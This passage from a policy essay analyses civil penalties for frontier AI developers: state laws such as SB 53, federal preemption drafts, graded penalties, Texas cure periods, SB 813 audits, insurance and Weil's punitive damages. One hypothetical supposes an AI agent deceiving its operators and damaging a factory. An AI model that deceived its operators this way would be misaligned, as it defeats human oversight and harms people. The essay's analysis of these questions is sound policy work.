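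Even if the state won, it could collect at most $1 million for a single violation, which might be less than the two sides' combined legal fees. A public ruling on how courts will read an ambiguous framework would be more valuable. It would give every developer with a similar sentence in its framework a reason to rewrite it, though some might do so only to weaken their commitments.

### Proposals to change or override these laws

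Congress could replace all of these penalties by passing a federal law that preempts, or overrides, state laws on the same subject, but it has not done so yet. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, who leads the privacy group EPIC, believes a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

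Federal pressure can still affect state AI legislation without a federal statute. Colorado's legislators replaced the state's 2024 AI law before any court had ruled on the lawsuits xAI and the Justice Department had brought against it. In Utah, the White House told a Republican senator that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill by another Republican, Doug Fiefia. The bill then died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia plans to reintroduce it.

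The main House proposal began in June 2026 as a discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes penalties for large developers of up to $1 million per violation per day, as well as audits every six months. The draft would also have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models.

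This draft would have barred states from enforcing their own rules on model development and made fines much larger. A developer that left its framework unpublished for 60 days could have owed $60 million, compared with $1 million in California if a court counted the failure as one violation. A daily fine is harder to apply when a developer fails to run a required test before a release. A court would have to decide whether the violation ended at release or continued until somebody ran the test.

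Obernolte and Trahan split up their draft and introduced its safety rules as the FRONTIER Act in July. According to Trahan's office, the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Most of the state penalties enforce duties in those areas.

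Trahan changed her approach after Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections. On November 19 she published an outline of a version that would let stricter state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

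The industry's main argument for preemption is that companies need one set of rules. At a debate in December, Matt Schruers, who runs the trade group CCIA, said that inconsistent state laws are especially costly for smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This is a weak objection to these penalties, which apply mainly to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, though it may be true of AI laws in general. The three laws are also so similar that Davis Wright Tremaine thinks they have created a national standard in practice.

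Fiefia made a better argument against a three-year freeze when he said that "three years is a lifetime in AI". States would have been unable to correct mistakes such as the narrow definition of a reportable incident. He accepted, though, that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and most of the duties in these laws concern such risks.

State legislators can also write preemption into their own bills. Another Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would stop applying once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements for frontier developers. A state that passed such a bill would lose its penalties even if the federal ones were weaker.

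Some proposals would make developers pay more when harm occurs, but through damages rather than civil penalties. Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 would let people sue developers for negligence and under strict liability when AI systems cause harm, including financial loss and psychological anguish. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) adds that states could still pass more protective laws. The draft is closer to Anthropic's 2024 idea of liability for harm than to SB 1047's penalty clause, because the money would go to the people who were hurt, but it would cover far smaller harms than Anthropic had in mind.

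Other proposals would restore requirements that the states removed. A Senate draft reported in September would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In November, California published recommendations for further legislation that included safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). Such duties would reopen the question of what should trigger a penalty, because the government would again be judging a developer's precautions as well as its paperwork.

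If Congress leaves stricter state laws in force, someone will have to decide whether a higher penalty makes a law stricter. A state might copy every federal duty but cap penalties at ten times the federal maximum. A developer could argue that the state's law protects the public no better because it requires the same conduct. The state could answer that companies are more likely to obey a duty that carries a larger fine.

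## Penalties that rise with harm, and other combined designs

A company that breaks California's air-pollution rules can owe a civil penalty even if nobody falls ill, and a larger one if somebody dies. Legislators could write AI laws the same way instead of choosing between penalizing noncompliance and penalizing harm. They could also reserve civil penalties for harm and leave earlier enforcement to courts, auditors or insurers.

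The earlier example shows how much difference each arrangement would make. The developer can save $6 million by skipping a test that it promised to run. The state detects and proves 40 percent of such violations, but the chance that the developer will cause an accident and then lose in court is only 0.5 percent.

### A base penalty that rises with danger and injury

California's air-pollution law sets its lowest maximum penalty at $5,000, according to Public.Law's *Health and Safety Code section 42402*, and the state doesn't have to prove fault or injury to collect a penalty at this level. The maximum rises with the violator's state of mind and the result of the violation. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1897 (Wicks)* (2022) lists most of the higher maximums. Each day of violation counts separately.

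| The violator's conduct | Maximum if nobody is hurt | Maximum after serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|
| No proof of fault | $5,000, or $10,000 unless the violator disproves fault | $15,000 if a considerable number of people suffer actual injury |
| Negligent | $25,000 | $100,000 |
| Knew of the emission and failed to correct it | $40,000 | $250,000 |
| Wilful | $75,000 | $250,000, or $1 million for a corporation |

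Public.Law's *Health and Safety code section 42402.3* also raises the penalty for creating danger. A corporation that wilfully or recklessly creates an unreasonable risk of death or great bodily injury can owe $500,000 even if nobody is hurt. Nearly half of the increase from $75,000 to $1 million applies before any injury, so the penalty depends less on luck. This step doesn't cover mere negligence, so a negligent company that endangers a whole town but hurts nobody still faces a maximum of $25,000.

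Vague words also matter less under a graded penalty than "imminent" did in SB 1047. If a court reads "unreasonable risk" narrowly in an air-pollution case, the state still collects the lower penalty.

Another part of the air-pollution law would suit AI. According to CalMatters' *AB 1465* (2024), a court setting a penalty must consider both the extent of the harm and the "unproven or innovative nature of the control equipment". A similar instruction in an AI law would let a judge impose a smaller penalty on a developer whose new safeguard failed despite an honest effort. This would partly address Anthropic's worry about punishing companies while nobody knows which precautions work.

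The weak point is the size of the base penalty. The legislator who introduced AB 1897, a 2022 bill to raise penalties for refineries, complained that a $10,000 ceiling seemed "a minor cost of doing business". In 2024, legislators responded to similar concerns by allowing penalties up to three times as high for large polluters that need a federal operating permit.

Legislators writing AI laws could easily make the same mistake, because a large penalty for killing people attracts less opposition than a large penalty for skipping a test. In the example, the developer is 80 times as likely to pay for noncompliance as for harm. Legislators would therefore have to add $80 to the penalty for harm for every dollar they cut from the base penalty to keep the same deterrence. If the base penalty were $5 million, its expected cost would be $2 million, and the extra penalty for harm would have to exceed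 $800 million to get the developer to run the test.

Cal/OSHA bases its penalties first on the class of violation. A missing record is usually a "regulatory" violation, while Cal/OSHA's *SB 606 Proposed Regulations* describes a "serious" violation as one involving a "realistic possibility" of death or serious physical harm. An injury mostly removes discounts on the penalty instead of raising the maximum.

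Suppose an employer with 200 workers commits a serious violation of medium extent and likelihood. Under the 2024 rules in Justia's *California Code of Regulations*, the penalty starts at $18,000. A good safety programme takes off 30 percent and a good record another 10 percent, leaving $10,800. If the employer fixes the hazard in time, the agency halves that to $5,400. But if the violation killed somebody, the employer owes the full $18,000, because the Labor Code, as reproduced by FindLaw, then allows a reduction only for the size of the business.

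The death more than triples the penalty here, but the penalty for an ordinary serious violation still can't exceed $25,000. Wilfulness can raise the penalty much further, to a maximum of $162,851 (Cal/OSHA, 2025), so an employer who knowingly ignores a rule and hurts nobody can owe several times as much as one whose carelessness kills a worker. That makes sense if the aim is to influence decisions, because an employer controls whether it knowingly breaks a rule but not whether anyone dies.

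### Court orders first, money later

SB 1047 combined early injunctions with a main penalty that applied only if there was harm or an imminent threat. California's radiation law has a similar condition. Public.Law's *Health and Safety Code section 115220* allows a penalty of up to $5,000 a day against someone who breaks the rules intentionally or through gross negligence, or who disobeys an order from the state health department, but only if this "causes a substantial danger to the health of others". That is looser than requiring actual harm because nobody has to fall ill. But read literally, it lets a company ignore an order and owe nothing under this section if the danger turns out to be small.

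An AI law should at least fix that problem by allowing a penalty whenever a developer disobeys an order. But that penalty would do little to prevent the original violation. If the state caught the developer in the example and a court ordered it to run the test, the developer would spend the $6 million it should have spent already. With a 40 percent chance of getting caught, skipping the test costs an average of $2.4 million plus the small expected penalty for harm, compared with $6 million for running it at once.

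### Time to fix a violation

A cure period gives a violator time to fix the problem before the state can penalise it. Texas included one in its general AI law, which took effect in January 2026. The law prohibits, among other things, developing an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage suicide. It doesn't require safety tests, so the developer would not violate it by skipping one. Another state could attach the same enforcement terms to a law that does require them.

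Under the Texas Legislature's *Chapter 552. Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), the attorney general must send a company written notice identifying the violation, then wait 60 days before suing. If the company cures the violation in that time, documents how it did so and changes its policies to prevent a repeat, the attorney general can't sue.

| If the company does not cure the violation | Penalty |
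|---|---|
| A violation that it could have cured | $10,000 to $12,000 |
| A violation that nobody could cure | $80,000 to $200,000 |
| A violation that continues | $2,000 to $40,000 a day |

The daily penalty gives a developer good reason to respond to a notice, but not to obey the law before one arrives. The developer can skip the test, wait to see whether the attorney general finds out, and then run it late. This costs $2.4 million on average, the same as waiting for a court order. A company that falsely claims to have cured a violation risks only the smallest penalty on the list for that claim, though it could also owe the daily penalty if the violation continues.

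A cure period can leave the public at risk for much longer than the wait for a court order, however. A judge can act within days in an emergency, but in Texas the 60-day wait applies to any lawsuit under the chapter, including one for an injunction. If a developer let people download a dangerous model, copies would have plenty of time to spread during those two months.

It is also unclear whether a developer can cure the failure to run a test before release. It can run the test afterwards, but the release will already have happened. Texas's law doesn't define a curable violation, so a court would have to decide. If the court ruled the violation uncurable, the developer could owe up to $200,000, which is still far less than the $6 million it saved.

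Cure periods work much better for missing documents and honest disagreements. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, the attorney general could have sent OpenAI a notice explaining how the state read the company's ambiguous framework. A legislature could allow a short cure period for such cases but exclude repeat violations and releases that the developer can't reverse.

### Safe harbours and SB 813

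A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets conditions set in advance. Texas law has a limited one, under which a company can't be held liable if it discovers its own violation through testing, or through an internal review while substantially complying with a recognised framework for managing AI risk. This gives companies a reason to look for problems, but the law doesn't explicitly require them to fix what they find. A developer could therefore argue that it is safe from penalties even if it leaves the violation unfixed.

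California's SB 813 began as a much broader safe harbour. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a draft under which the attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the developer could have used the certificate as a complete defence to a lawsuit, except in a case of intentional misconduct. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers.

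The committee objected that immunity removes a company's reason to be careful and leaves injured people to bear losses that others caused. Another problem was that the defence depended on whether the model had a certificate at the time of the injury, so a developer that obtained one and then stopped running its promised tests could have kept its defence until the certifier found out.

By July 2026, legislators had removed the defence. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a bill about standards for auditors that contains no immunity. The final version, which Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, directs the Government Operations Agency to designate expert auditors, called independent verification organizations, but doesn't require any developer to hire one. An auditor can accept the market rate from the company it examines, as long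 as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

SB 813, as signed, doesn't contain a safe harbour. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit met a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The law firm article *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), on Mondaq, calls this phrase unclear and suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An injured person could also use the audit against the developer if it revealed a danger the developer ignored.

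The clause applies only to lawsuits that allege harm, so it does not help a developer if the attorney general sues under SB 53 over a skipped test that hurt nobody. The developer could still offer the audit as ordinary evidence that its violation was not severe.

### Required insurance and damages for near-disasters

A legislature could also require developers to carry insurance for the harm they might cause. This adds little for a company that can already pay, but it can help when a developer has too few assets to cover the harm, as bonds did with Texas drillers. An insurer could refuse to cover a model until the developer ran the test it had promised. That would put pressure on the developer before any harm occurred, and the state wouldn't have to prove a violation.

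That depends on the insurer having enough at stake. Suppose skipping the test adds a 0.001 percent chance of a $1 trillion disaster, and the insurer has agreed to pay up to $5 billion. If the victims would win half the time, the insurer's expected loss from the skipped test is $25,000, while the public's is $10 million. The insurer would have little reason to check. A much larger policy would give it more reason, but insurers may not sell one for a risk with no record of past losses.

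In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages when an AI system does limited harm in a way that shows it could have done something far worse. No court can make a company pay for a disaster whose damages exceed its assets or that destroys the courts themselves, so Weil would make it pay for the risk of that disaster in these smaller cases. He would allow this even if nobody at the company had acted maliciously or recklessly. He also supports strict liability and required insurance.

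Suppose the developer releases an AI agent without the promised test. The agent deceives its operators and does $2 million of damage at a factory. Skipping the test added a 1 percent chance of an accident like this, and the same tendency to deceive added the 0.001 percent chance of the $1 trillion disaster. The punitive damages should then be:

*expected harm from the disaster ÷ chance of the smaller accident = $10 million ÷ 0.01 = $1 billion*

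If the developer were certain to lose in court after a factory accident, skipping the test would now cost it about $10 million on average, so it would run the test. If it had an even chance of winning, the court would have to double the award to $2 billion to keep the expected cost the same. A developer with $20 billion could pay either award, but not $1 trillion.

SB 1047's penalty clause roughly followed the same idea, since a small injury could have led to a fine for carelessness about a catastrophic risk. But the developer's maximum fine of $20 million for a first violation would have been only 2 percent of the fine this calculation requires.

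Weil's proposal has serious difficulties. The calculation depends on the probability of a disaster that has never happened, and juries would have to choose between experts whose estimates might differ a thousandfold. Constitutional law could also be an obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be valid, and $1 billion is 500 times the factory's loss. The Court had upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation in *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), partly because the defendant's conduct could have done much greater harm. Even so, a company would surely challenge a billion-dollar award as unconstitutional.

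The proposal also works only if a smaller accident happens first. If a dangerous model causes no trouble until it contributes to a catastrophe, there is no earlier case in which to charge the developer for the risk. Insurance wouldn't necessarily fill that gap. California generally doesn't let insurers pay punitive damages, so requiring insurance there wouldn't ensure that a small company could pay them.

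### One skipped test under each design

The next table covers a developer that skips a promised test. In the last column, the test would have prevented one person's injury. The Texas row assumes that a law requires the developer to keep its promise, and the SB 813 row assumes that SB 53 applies.

| Design | Nobody is hurt | One person is injured |
|---|---|---|
| Graded penalty | A base penalty, or more if the release was unreasonably dangerous | A higher penalty |
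| Court orders first, money later | Possibly an order to run the test, but no penalty | A penalty |
| Cure period on Texas's terms | Nothing if the developer cures the violation within 60 days of notice | The same, though a court might be more willing to call the violation uncurable |
| SB 813 as signed | No safe harbour, so a penalty of up to $1 million under SB 53 | The same penalty, with any qualifying audit relevant to the victim's lawsuit |
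| Required insurance with Weil's punitive damages | Possibly a higher premium or a refusal of cover | Compensation, plus punitive damages if the injury reveals a much larger danger |

In each case, the injured person could also sue for damages under ordinary law. The 2025 draft of SB 813 would have let a developer with a valid certificate defeat that lawsuit even though it had skipped the test. The developer would still have owed the state a penalty under SB 53.

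### When rules and liability strengthen or weaken each other

Shavell favoured using safety rules and liability together, and adding a second test to the example shows what each can contribute. Suppose this test would cost $3 million and prevent $8 million of expected harm. The developer knows about it but never promised to run it, and regulators haven't heard of it. If victims win half of their cases, the developer expects to pay $4 million in damages for skipping the second test and $5 million for skipping the promised one. The noncompliance penalty has an expected cost of $8 million, but it applies only to the promised test.

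| Policy | Promised test, costing $6 million | Extra test, costing $3 million |
|---|---|---|
| Damages only | Skips it | Runs it |
| Noncompliance penalty only | Runs it | Skips it |
| Both | Runs it | Runs it |
| Both, but with immunity from damages for developers that keep their promises | Runs it | Skips it |

Neither policy alone gets the developer to run both tests. Adding a safe harbour removes part of the benefit of combining them, because once the developer has run the promised test, it is immune from paying for harm from any other danger and has no financial reason to spend another $3 million on the other test. A weaker protection, such as treating the audit as evidence of care, would keep some of the incentive to run it.

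If courts often blamed careful developers by mistake, a safe harbour could still help by stopping those developers from wasting money or abandoning useful products. It would also do less damage if the official standard already included the extra test. But a legislature that trusts the standard that much has to believe that regulators or auditors know nearly everything the developer knows, which is unlikely while the science is changing quickly.

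Rules can also make liability work better. Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a court can presume that a defendant was careless if the defendant broke a safety law and caused the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent. An injured person might use a developer's violation of SB 53 this way. She would still have to show that the violation caused her injury, but records that SB 53 requires for enforcement could help her do that.

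Combining penalties with damages can lead to too much caution as well as too little. With an $8 million expected penalty and $5 million in expected damages, a developer would spend up to $13 million on a promised test that prevents only $10 million of harm. The risk of overspending is smaller if the developer can amend its protocol and drop the test openly. A court could also reduce the penalty when the developer has already paid damages for the same violation.

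A company with little money creates the opposite problem, because the state and the victims may have to compete for it. Suppose a start-up has $50 million and its violation causes $50 million of injuries. If the state collects a $20 million penalty first, only $30 million is left for the victims. The conflict is worst when the penalty rises after an injury, since the state then demands the most money just when victims need it. Legislators could avoid this by requiring the company to compensate victims before it pays the state.
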